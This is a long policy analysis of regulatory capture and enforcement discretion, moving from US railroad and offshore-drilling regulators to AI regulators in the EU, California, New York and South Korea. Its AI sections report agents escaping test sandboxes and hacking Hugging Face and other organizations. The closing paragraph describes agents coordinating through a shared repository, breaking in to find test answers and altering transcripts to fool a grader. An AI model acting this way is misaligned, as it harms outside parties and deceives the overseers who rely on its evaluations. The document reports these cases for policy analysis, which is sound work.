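The count is a harsh measure because it includes only recommendations that the board has closed as acceptably resolved, so a rule that FRA is still writing counts the same as one it has refused to write. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2008) reported a much higher figure, finding that FRA had closed 133 of the 177 board recommendations the office examined. But the board can also close a recommendation because it has given up on it. By July 2024 it had closed 116 recommendations to FRA as unacceptably handled, according to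 the NTSB's *Examining the state of rail safety in the aftermath of the derailment* (2024).

The dispute was still going on in September 2026, when the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that FRA had yet to implement 95 recommendations and that the board had rated FRA's response to 40 percent of them unacceptable. FRA replied that it had sent comments on 44 of the 95 and was waiting for an answer, according to Mass Transit. Homendy also acknowledged that FRA and the railroads had implemented hundreds of recommendations since 1967.

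The board's advice is a poor definition of the public interest, because the board's job is to prevent accidents, while a regulator must also consider what each rule would cost. Two of the cases that Murphy and colleagues describe are stronger evidence of capture. After a 1980 derailment in Kentucky, the board asked FRA to limit how worn a rail could get before the railroad had to replace it. An FRA-sponsored study found in 1998 that such limits would improve safety, but FRA set none. In 2021 an Amtrak train derailed on worn BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, killing three people. The board found that the limits would have required BNSF to replace the rail.

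The other case concerns fatigue among train crews. Congress told the department to require, by late 2012, that railroads adopt plans for managing fatigue, and FRA finished the rule in 2022. Congress had stated the public interest, and FRA acted on it ten years late. That meets the first two parts of the test, but it doesn't show that railroads caused the delay. Rules take a long time to write, and an agency with few staff can miss a deadline by years even if railroads do nothing to slow it down.

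The evidence of industry action is best for positive train control, a system that brakes a train automatically if the crew misses a signal or goes too fast. Congress ordered railroads to install it by the end of 2015. The Association of American Railroads, the large railroads' trade group, sued FRA over the rule and lobbied for a delay. It spent $69 million on lobbying across all issues from 2008 through 2015, but its filings don't show how much went to this one. Two months before the deadline, Congress postponed it to 2018, with extensions to 2020. In December 2017 an Amtrak train in Washington State entered a 30-mile-an-hour curve at 80 and derailed, killing three passengers. The board found that the system could have prevented the accident.

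The railroads got the delay from Congress after FRA had written the rule they opposed, so the case provides little evidence about whether FRA was captured. It also shows a weakness in using statutes to define the public interest, since a delay that Congress enacts can never count as a departure from it. Judging the delay requires another measure, such as comparing the deaths it allowed with the cost and difficulty of installing the system sooner. The association blamed the delay on the complexity and scale of the technology.

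FRA has recently responded much faster to the industry. In May 2025 the association asked to replace some human track inspections with automated ones. Seven months later, on 5 December, FRA granted a waiver that lets participating railroads halve their weekly visual inspections if they meet certain conditions. FRA also adopted the association's proposed rule on technical violations within about a year. The board, by contrast, has waited more than 45 years for a limit on rail wear.

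This case meets the industry-action part of the test better than the older cases, because the association asked for specific changes and got them. But the administration had invited requests to cut regulation, and a president who campaigns on deregulation can grant them without pressure from railroads. A waiver also takes less work than a new rule.

It also isn't clear yet whether the waiver harms the public. Automated equipment is good at finding some faults, such as rails that have spread too far apart, but it is designed to detect less than a third of the problems human inspectors look for. FRA could settle this by comparing broken rails and derailments on lines that use the waiver with those on similar lines that don't.

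FRA does not always side with the railroads. Under the Biden administration it required two-person crews on freight trains despite strong opposition from the large railroads, which lost a court challenge to the rule in August 2026, according to People's World. A strongly captured agency would be very unlikely to impose that rule. FRA's swings between administrations look more like political control than steady industry control.

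### The Union Pacific assessment

On 4 April 2024 FRA began interviewing Union Pacific workers to assess the company's safety culture, as part of its assessments of all the large railroads after the derailment in East Palestine, Ohio. It stopped about two weeks later. FRA's chief safety officer, Karl Alexy, wrote to the company that workers across its network had been coached to give particular answers, and that some had orders to report any approach by FRA to a supervisor. Others were reluctant to talk because they feared retaliation, according to *FRA halts safety culture assessment of Union Pacific, citing coaching of workers* (Lassen, 2024).

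Union Pacific apologized for any confusion and said it had only meant to prepare its employees. A spokeswoman said the concerns centered on one manager, who had sent FRA's questions to his department (Funk, 2024, *Union Pacific undermined regulators' efforts to assess safety, US agency says*). Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), doubted that one employee could account for what FRA had found in 23 states. She also noted that Union Pacific's derailment rate was 30 percent higher than that of any other large railroad.

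The public interest is clear here, since FRA cannot assess a company's safety culture if workers are afraid to answer honestly. Someone at the company acted, whether to mislead FRA or to help nervous employees. But FRA's behavior did not shift toward the company's interest. FRA ended the interviews because it would not accept tainted answers, and it reported the problem to Congress. Two months earlier its head, Bose (2024), had accused Union Pacific of putting cost-cutting ahead of safety. In fiscal 2025, inspectors also recommended penalties for a larger share of defects at Union Pacific than at any other large railroad.

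So this was at most an attempt to influence the regulator. It still benefited the company, which avoided an outside assessment for the time being and carried out its own instead. FRA planned to return in late 2024 or early 2025. If a company can postpone an assessment indefinitely by interfering with it, the regulator's integrity doesn't help much. FRA could reduce the incentive to interfere by interviewing workers away from company property and treating interference as a reason for more inspections.

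### Offshore oil before Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling and also collected the government's revenue from it. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a spill of more than four million barrels of oil. Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster*, describes MMS as, at first glance, perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history. Government investigators had reported that some MMS employees accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry.

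Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, argues that MMS also let companies draft regulations that suited their interests and granted hundreds of exemptions. MMS had no rule requiring a negative-pressure test, which checks whether a sealed well is leaking. The presidential commission on the spill, in a passage reprinted by the blog Landowner Law (2011), called the crew's misreading of that test a major cause of the blowout.

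Carrigan nevertheless doubts the simple story of capture. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), he told a seminar that the misconduct occurred largely in the revenue unit, which was based in Colorado, while the staff who regulated drilling worked mostly near the Gulf. The commission's chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses played a role in the blowout, according to a passage quoted by Bud's Offshore Energy. But the separation was not complete, since Carpenter and Moss cite a May 2010 *New York Times* story about fraternizing and drugs at an MMS office in Louisiana.

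Carrigan puts more weight on politics. Congress, presidents and the public wanted more energy production, and for years Congress watched how well MMS collected money and paid little attention to how well it regulated. MMS's budget also favored revenue collection. Producing wells in water deeper than 1,000 feet increased from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009, and the number of inspectors did not keep pace.

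MMS comes closer to meeting the test than FRA does. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found MMS's rules inadequate for the risks of deepwater drilling, and companies plainly helped to write rules. It is harder to show that they did so to weaken the rules, or that MMS would have written better ones by itself. Regulators often adopt industry standards because the companies know the equipment best. The remaining explanation is that an underfunded agency gave politicians the oil production they wanted, which is different from capture. Weak capture also seems plausible. Whether it caused the blowout is a separate question, and the commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean.

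The diagnosis affected the remedy. The Interior Department began splitting up MMS a month after the spill to separate its conflicting missions. Carrigan thought this would do little to prevent another spill and could make coordination worse, since the two halves of MMS already had trouble sharing data on oil production. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reported that the department later requested $100 million more and 200 new inspectors. That request dealt more directly with the problems Carrigan described.

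### What a settlement ratio can show

A low settlement ratio is weak evidence of capture because agencies that have not been captured also settle for less than they demand. Suppose we initially put the chance that an industry has captured a given agency at 10 percent, and that 80 percent of captured agencies and 60 percent of others collect less than three quarters of what they demand. Learning that this agency collects less than three quarters raises the chance of capture only to 13 percent.

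Suppose an auditor finds that the agency dropped well-supported charges, against its lawyers' advice, just after an executive called the head of the agency. If auditors would find this at 20 percent of captured agencies and 1 percent of others, the chance of capture rises from 10 percent to 69 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why one well-documented file can be stronger evidence than a year of averages.

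The ratio also depends on the size of the demand. A captured agency could demand $1,000 for a violation that deserves $10,000, collect all of it and report a ratio of 100 percent. The ratio would not show any leniency in FRA's usual $1,000 demand for violations of the limits on working hours.

Other evidence separates the explanations better:

| Evidence | Too few staff | Weak cases | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
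| Charges the agency drops | Minor or old ones | Poorly proved ones | Well-proved ones that the industry cares about |
| Effect of hiring more lawyers | Fines rise | Little change | Little change |
| Effect of better evidence from inspectors | Little change | Fines rise | Little change |
| When leniency increases | As the backlog grows | After the agency loses cases | After requests from the industry |

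Signs of capture and of reasonable leniency can overlap. If companies lobbied successfully for a smaller agency budget, the agency really is short of staff, but the capture happened in the legislature. Investigators would then need lobbying records and budget requests as well as case files.

An agency could also test its own decisions by removing the company names from 200 closed files and asking lawyers at another safety regulator what settlement they would have accepted. FRA could include the 29 Union Pacific cases that it closed without a penalty on one day in September 2025. If the outside lawyers thought most of those charges were provable, weak evidence would not explain the decision, and the next step would be to find out from FRA's lawyers who had proposed dropping the charges.

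For rules, the equivalent is a public log of every request, whether from the railroads, the unions or the NTSB, with the date, FRA's answer and its reason. A Federal Railroad Administration (2023) report to Congress already covers part of this, because a 2008 law requires a yearly account of what the government has done about each open NTSB recommendation. The railroads' association asked for changes to 80 regulations in 2025. If FRA granted the association's requests much faster and more often than those from the unions and the NTSB under presidents of both parties, a change of administration could not explain the difference. FRA would then have to defend it on the merits of the requests.

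## Where regulators of advanced AI now have discretion

Regulators of advanced AI have enforcement records that are only months old, so nobody can run tests like these on them yet. But the laws already specify which officials may be lenient, at what point, and how much money is at stake.

### Who decides in the European Union

The EU AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before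 August 2025, enforcement starts a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement work, but the Commission makes the decisions that bind companies. The conditions below come from *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

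| Step | Who decides | Conditions in the text | Nearest railroad equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | AI Office | None | Meeting with the railroad |
| Information request (Article 91) | Commission | The information is necessary to assess compliance | Check of the railroad's records |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | AI Office, after consulting a board of member states | The information was insufficient, or the office is investigating a systemic risk | Inspection |
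| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Special notice, compliance order or emergency order |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | Commission | The provider offers, during a dialogue, to reduce a systemic risk | Consent order |
| Fine (Article 101) | Commission | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Civil penalty |

Under the Act, officials "may" take each of these steps but are never required to, so the long American argument over the word "shall" has no counterpart here. The conditions for using these powers are also oddly uneven. The Commission can make a provider reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but on the wording alone it need only find that taking the model off the market is necessary and appropriate. A court would presumably ask for strong evidence before a model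 was withdrawn anyway, since EU law requires proportionality.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. An evaluator can get as much access to a model as the provider's employees have, including its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and can have the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluator tested. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. In an emergency, it can first order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence of a breach. It has five years to impose a fine, and each request or invitation to a dialogue restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

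The fine can reach 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for a provider that refuses to hand over information, not the 1 percent given by Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It sets no minimum and no amounts for particular breaches. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider has made. Article 101 does not list a poor record or an inability to pay, both of which American officials must weigh for railroads. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine, but it can also raise it, which makes an appeal riskier than it would be for a railroad.

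Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation offers a discount for settling. Bargaining is likely to happen earlier, over commitments. A provider of a systemic-risk model can offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. If the provider breaks the commitment, the Commission can reopen the case. It is less clear that the Commission could fine the provider for the breach alone, as FRA can under a consent order. Article 101's grounds for a fine include failing to comply with a measure the Commission "requested", but not breaking a commitment the provider volunteered. The article mentions such commitments only as a factor in setting the amount of a fine.

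Any provider can already get some leniency by signing a voluntary code of practice that spells out how to meet its duties. The European Commission says it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. Christoph adds that, in its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and warns other providers to expect more information requests. A company earns this leniency by signing, rather than by keeping a clean record as in Harrington's model, so it could keep the leniency for some time while complying badly.

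### The first four months

Before August 2026 the AI Office could only talk to providers. The European Commission describes these talks, which the office calls technical compliance dialogues, as "a first tool of choice" that the office would, if anything, use more once its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, recalls the supervision in that period as "very cooperative". But in March an official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, even the mandatory summary of training data, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

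The first formal requests went out on 24 August. (Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on the 26th.) One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent testing and how they monitor models in use. The other set escalated from informal dialogues to formal requests for more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined those dialogues.

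By then the office had a more serious matter to handle. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

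The Commission's tone hardened over the autumn. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had sent them information requests after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In a further round, the Office asked how many incidents there had been, whether any affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder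 to monitor.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

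One incident looks more like an ordinary enforcement case. In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI never filed an official incident report, a Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act requires companies to report any "serious" incident without undue delay, but leaves some doubt about how bad an incident has to be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable and that future incidents may not be. The AI Office therefore has a choice that FRA's lawyers would recognize. It can treat the missing report as a paperwork fault under an unclear rule, or as the kind of failure to disclose that keeps a regulator from finding other problems.

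### Models that are still in testing

A bigger legal doubt is whether the Act covers the incidents, since they happened before the companies had released the models or while they were testing them. The Act is product legislation, centred on placing products on the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori's view that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model in testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that current rules do not cover research, testing or development.

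The Commission rejects this and holds that a provider's duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Regnier told AFP that the law applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment.

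That route seems the most promising, because the duty to assess risk plainly covers development and the evidence would be the company's own planning documents. Ordering a model's withdrawal from the market would not help if it was never released, although the interim measures could stop a release. Another difficulty, according to Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, is that a provider can say it has shut the model down and now uses a different one.

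The doubt will affect any bargain, because the company's lawyers know that a regulator unsure of winning should settle for less.

### Dialogue or early penalties

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who said the AI Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. One good reason for this is that the office is still learning what competent safety work looks like, mostly from the companies, and a provider that expects a fine will have its lawyers answer every question. Another is that the summer's incidents came to light because the companies disclosed them. The economic models of self-reporting suggest that a large fine for the Hugging Face hack might discourage the next company from disclosing an incident.

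Researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's leaders before August, urging early use of the new powers and arguing that the regime's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. A second letter, in November, asked EU leaders to back the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories worried that the heaviest duties depend on providers' own declarations.

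The best evidence for imposing fines is Shimshack and Ward's study of paper mills, which found that fining one mill also improved compliance at neighboring mills. There are so few AI developers that all of them would quickly hear of a fine. But if the Court of Justice annulled the first fine, that would weaken deterrence just as quickly, and the law on testing is uncertain enough that this could happen.

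Christoph describes a middle course that the Commission has taken before. Under the Digital Services Act, its law for large online platforms, it opened formal proceedings against X within months and then against TikTok, Meta and others. None led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw information requests and preliminary findings. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter would fit that pattern. In March, the AI Office's own official complained that the companies with the most to disclose were the slowest to do it, which counts against relying on dialogue alone.

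### California, New York and South Korea

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which it calls frontier developers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A company can owe a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about its risks, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework.

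Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The law creates no inspectors, and a court, not an agency, decides whether a violation occurred. The Attorney General's discretion is therefore over whether to bring a case at all, which is closer to a prosecutor's discretion than to FRA's. The law does protect employees who report dangers, and from 2027 the state must publish yearly anonymized summaries of incidents and of those employees' reports.

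In the best-known allegation so far, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own framework. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, without the protections against misaligned behavior that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those protections for models that could also act on their own over long periods. The Attorney General did not announce a case at the time.

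The dispute shows a weakness in punishing companies for breaking their own promises. The more precise a company's framework is, the easier it is for the Attorney General to prove a violation. The law limits this problem by listing topics that each framework must cover, but it can't easily make companies be specific about them.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but Hochul negotiated them down before signing.

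South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 with fines of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government said it would impose none for at least a year. This leniency is open, since it applies to every company and everyone knows when it is due to end, but it won't deter companies that plan to wait until then to comply.

### The ceilings compared

The table applies each ceiling to a hypothetical developer with $40 billion in annual revenue.

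| Law | Highest penalty | Share of annual revenue | Revenue earned in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.2 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| South Korea | about $20,000 | 0.00005% | 16 seconds |

The maximum penalty in the EU is 1,200 times the maximum in California. California's statute doesn't specify whether a fault that lasts a month counts as one violation or thirty, so it is uncertain how many violations the state could charge. Railroad law, by contrast, makes each day a separate violation.

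Suppose finishing a safety test would delay a release by a week and cost the developer 1 percent of that week's revenue, or about $7.7 million. A company that cared only about money would skip the test in California even if it were certain to pay the full $1 million fine. In the EU, it would run the test if it thought the chance of a maximum fine for skipping it was above about 0.6 percent. This comparison overstates the EU's deterrent, since the Commission may never impose a fine near the maximum. FRA's average penalty demand is about a fifth of its ordinary maximum.

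The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, where it exceeds 3 percent of turnover. A start-up with €50 million in turnover could in theory be fined 30 percent of that. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent, above €9 billion.

Small penalties may still have some effect through publicity. OSHA's press releases changed behavior at workplaces that had paid no penalty, and a developer that sells to banks and hospitals might fear a public finding that it lied about safety more than the $1 million penalty. Nobody has measured this effect for AI companies.

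### What differs from the railroads

FRA makes hundreds of thousands of small decisions a year, and auditors can compare them. The AI Office will make a few large ones about a handful of companies, so its officials need not worry much about where to inspect. But with so few cases, outsiders can't usefully compare defect rates between offices or companies, and will have to judge the reasons given in each case. The AI Office's closest equivalent to an FRA inspector's warning about a defect is a problem it raises in a dialogue and the provider fixes quietly. The public has no count of these problems. Regnier told AFP that the rules had already made providers hand over information, but declined to give details.

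The work could still overwhelm the office. Soares reported that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more. FRA has over 300 inspectors for an industry whose technology changes slowly.

The standards for advanced AI are also less settled than those for railroads. A track inspector can check the distance between two rails against a fixed limit, but no number defines an acceptable risk that a model will help someone build a weapon, so a provider can nearly always argue that its judgment was reasonable. That argument matters more because the Commission must show intent or negligence, while a railroad is strictly liable for most violations. Unsettled standards also justify some leniency, since a company that followed the best practice of 2025 may look careless by the standards of 2027.

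AI companies hold almost all the evidence. An FRA inspector can walk up to a freight car and inspect it, but the AI Office learned of the summer's hacks from the companies' briefings. Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model itself, but only after it has found the documents insufficient or has a systemic risk to investigate. Foreign governments can also delay testing. AFP reported that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders, and an EU official thought it could happen again.

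Complaints may help check the Commission's discretion. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the provider. If a complaint led to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them. A track worker who thinks FRA was too lenient with a railroad has no such right. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

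Fines imposed after harm occurs suit harms that are frequent and limited. If a model helped to cause $50 billion in damage, the largest EU fine on the hypothetical developer would equal 2.4 percent of the damage, and a developer facing claims that large might not be able to pay the fine or the claims. For harms of this size, deterrence has to come from penalties for earlier failures, such as a skipped evaluation or a missing report. These are the violations a busy regulator is most tempted to call technical.

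Both FRA and the AI Office face political pressure from Washington, but for the AI Office that pressure comes from a foreign government. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so fining one of them is also a trade matter. American states face federal pressure too, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. If the Commission settles with an American developer for a small penalty next year, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the evidence was weak, the Commission's lawyers had too many other cases, or the Commission feared tariffs. The settlement would come close to the definition of capture only if the company's own lobbying had influenced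 it.

### Research on industry influence

Most research on capture in AI policy concerns the writing of rules, because until 2026 there was almost no enforcement to study. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about, as a channel of influence. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten named the industry's influence over academic research through funding and jobs, and nine named its control of information.

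These interviews show what informed people suspect, but not how often it happens or how much it changes a rule. The sample was small, and the experts were describing a policy debate with very few binding rules. Still, of the channels of influence, control of information should apply most directly to enforcement. An office that learns what a reasonable evaluation is from the companies it evaluates could become lenient without any official choosing to be.

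*Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that model providers got dedicated workshops with the experts drafting the EU's code of practice, while most civil-society participants had far more limited ways to comment. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and the drafters had an obvious reason to consult the only people who had built such models. But the code now guides enforcement against everyone who signed it, so whatever the providers gained in those workshops will affect each later decision about who is complying.

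New York's penalties come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture. The legislature had stated a public interest and set penalties for violating it, technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and the final law cut those penalties by 90 percent. Hochul had another reason for the cut, though. She wanted to match California so that developers would not face two different regimes. The cut would count as capture only if lobbying, rather than the wish for uniform rules, explains an appreciable part of it, and the public record of the negotiations is too thin to tell.

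## How to write enforcement rules for an AI regulator

If an AI regulator sets written limits on its leniency before it reaches its first settlement, outsiders can compare the settlement with those limits, and officials under pressure can cite them. The drafter has nine choices to make, listed below roughly in the order a case would reach them.

### Who inspects, and what they may see

A regulator can use its own staff, license private firms, or place evaluators inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes the last option as part of a federal law that would also include risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves its successors, and a power to hold development back until safety catches up. The evaluators would have "employee-like access". They could work for the government or for private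 organizations with a government license, on the model of bank supervision, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed commentary.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies makes sense because the evidence is in internal test logs that an outsider would not know to request. But companies can quietly limit what evaluators see. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports embedding and reports that the laboratories have let evaluators in without giving them all that employees see, partly to protect trade secrets. Governments can also limit access. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August 2026 two American bank regulators told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they may look. The law should therefore list what evaluators may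 see, including test logs, model weights and the company's internal incident reports.

Evaluators may also lack independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. A firm with a billion-dollar client has an obvious reason to soften its findings, though these ties don't show that anyone has done so.

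The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than any statute could, and that the government can revoke the license of a verifier whose work fails. The newsletter writer amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, worries that too few firms will qualify as verifiers and that the shortage will have the same effect as a ban. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

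Gottheimer's approach looks better while there are so few companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private market. Ten resident evaluators at each laboratory would total about 50 people. Finding them is harder than paying them, because most researchers who can evaluate these systems work for the laboratories (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026). A levy on developers could fund competitive salaries, and the regulator could hire private specialists for particular tests, provided the company being tested never chooses or pays them directly.

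### Who recommends a penalty, and who settles it

One official could both investigate a violation and negotiate the penalty. This is quick, and the negotiator already knows the case, but the official's friendships or job prospects could decide the outcome. Resident evaluators are especially exposed to such influence because they eat lunch with the people they report on. Employees will also stop talking to them if they negotiate fines.

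A safer arrangement is for evaluators to record every defect in a log that a separate enforcement team reads. That team recommends a penalty and negotiates, and a senior official who took no part in the talks signs the settlement. Similarly, when an airline reports its own violation to the FAA, a senior manager must agree to the inspector's decision to accept the report. With perhaps a dozen AI cases a year, the extra signature adds little work. The file should also list every contact about the case from company executives or politicians, because an investigation of regulatory capture would need that evidence.

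### A schedule, or case-by-case sums

Fixed penalties and case-by-case penalties both work worse for AI than for railroads. A single fixed penalty for a late report would apply to both a harmless glitch and a disaster. If the regulator set penalties case by case, there would be too few cases to tell whether a penalty was fair or a favor to the company.

A matrix is a reasonable compromise. It sets a penalty based on the harm done and the company's conduct, and the lawyers must give written reasons to depart from it. The invented example below covers the safety lapse behind an incident, for a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue. It assumes a ceiling like the EU's, because almost every cell exceeds California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

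| Harm outside the company | Careful | Negligent | Reckless, or concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2 million | $20 million |
| Outside systems entered, damage repaired | $2 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| Lasting damage or injury | $20 million | $100 million | $400 million |

The penalty for a late report grows by $1 million a day for up to 100 days, so a company that has missed the deadline still saves money by reporting sooner.

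### A floor on settlements

Without a minimum settlement, negotiators can bargain a well-chosen initial penalty down to almost nothing, and a powerful company will press them to do so. The minimum suggested for FRA, 60 percent of the provable amount, would also suit an AI regulator, with the same drawbacks. At the AI regulator, only the head of the agency should be able to waive it, in a published note, which would make exceptions embarrassing.

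### Credit for companies that report themselves

An AI regulator will depend on reports from the companies for most of what it knows about accidents in their laboratories, so this rule probably matters more than the size of any fine. Aviation has the most developed model. The idea dates from 1992, when the FAA offered to forgo fines for violations that companies disclosed, according to AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*. Under FAA's *AC 00-58A*, the 2006 version, the company received a letter of correction instead. The current rules, in FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), go further, and the agency takes no action at all on a report that it accepts and does not later reject. It accepts one only if:

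- the company reported the violation within 24 hours of detecting it, and before the FAA learned of it in some other way
- the violation was neither reckless nor intentional
- it does not cast doubt on the company's fitness to hold its certificate
- the company acted immediately to stop it
- the company proposes a "comprehensive fix", on a schedule the FAA accepts, and later audits itself to see whether the fix worked

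The FAA closes the case once it is satisfied that the company has done everything it promised, including the audit. It can reopen the case if it finds otherwise. If a report fails the conditions, the FAA rejects it, investigates the violation, and may use the whole report as evidence.

The AI incidents of summer 2026 show how such rules would fare in a laboratory. The Hugging Face hack happened while OpenAI was testing a research model's ability to exploit software flaws. Its agents communicated through a software repository that their supposedly separate test environments shared. Together they broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find some of the test answers. They then altered their transcripts to fool the automated grader, according to The American Conservative.

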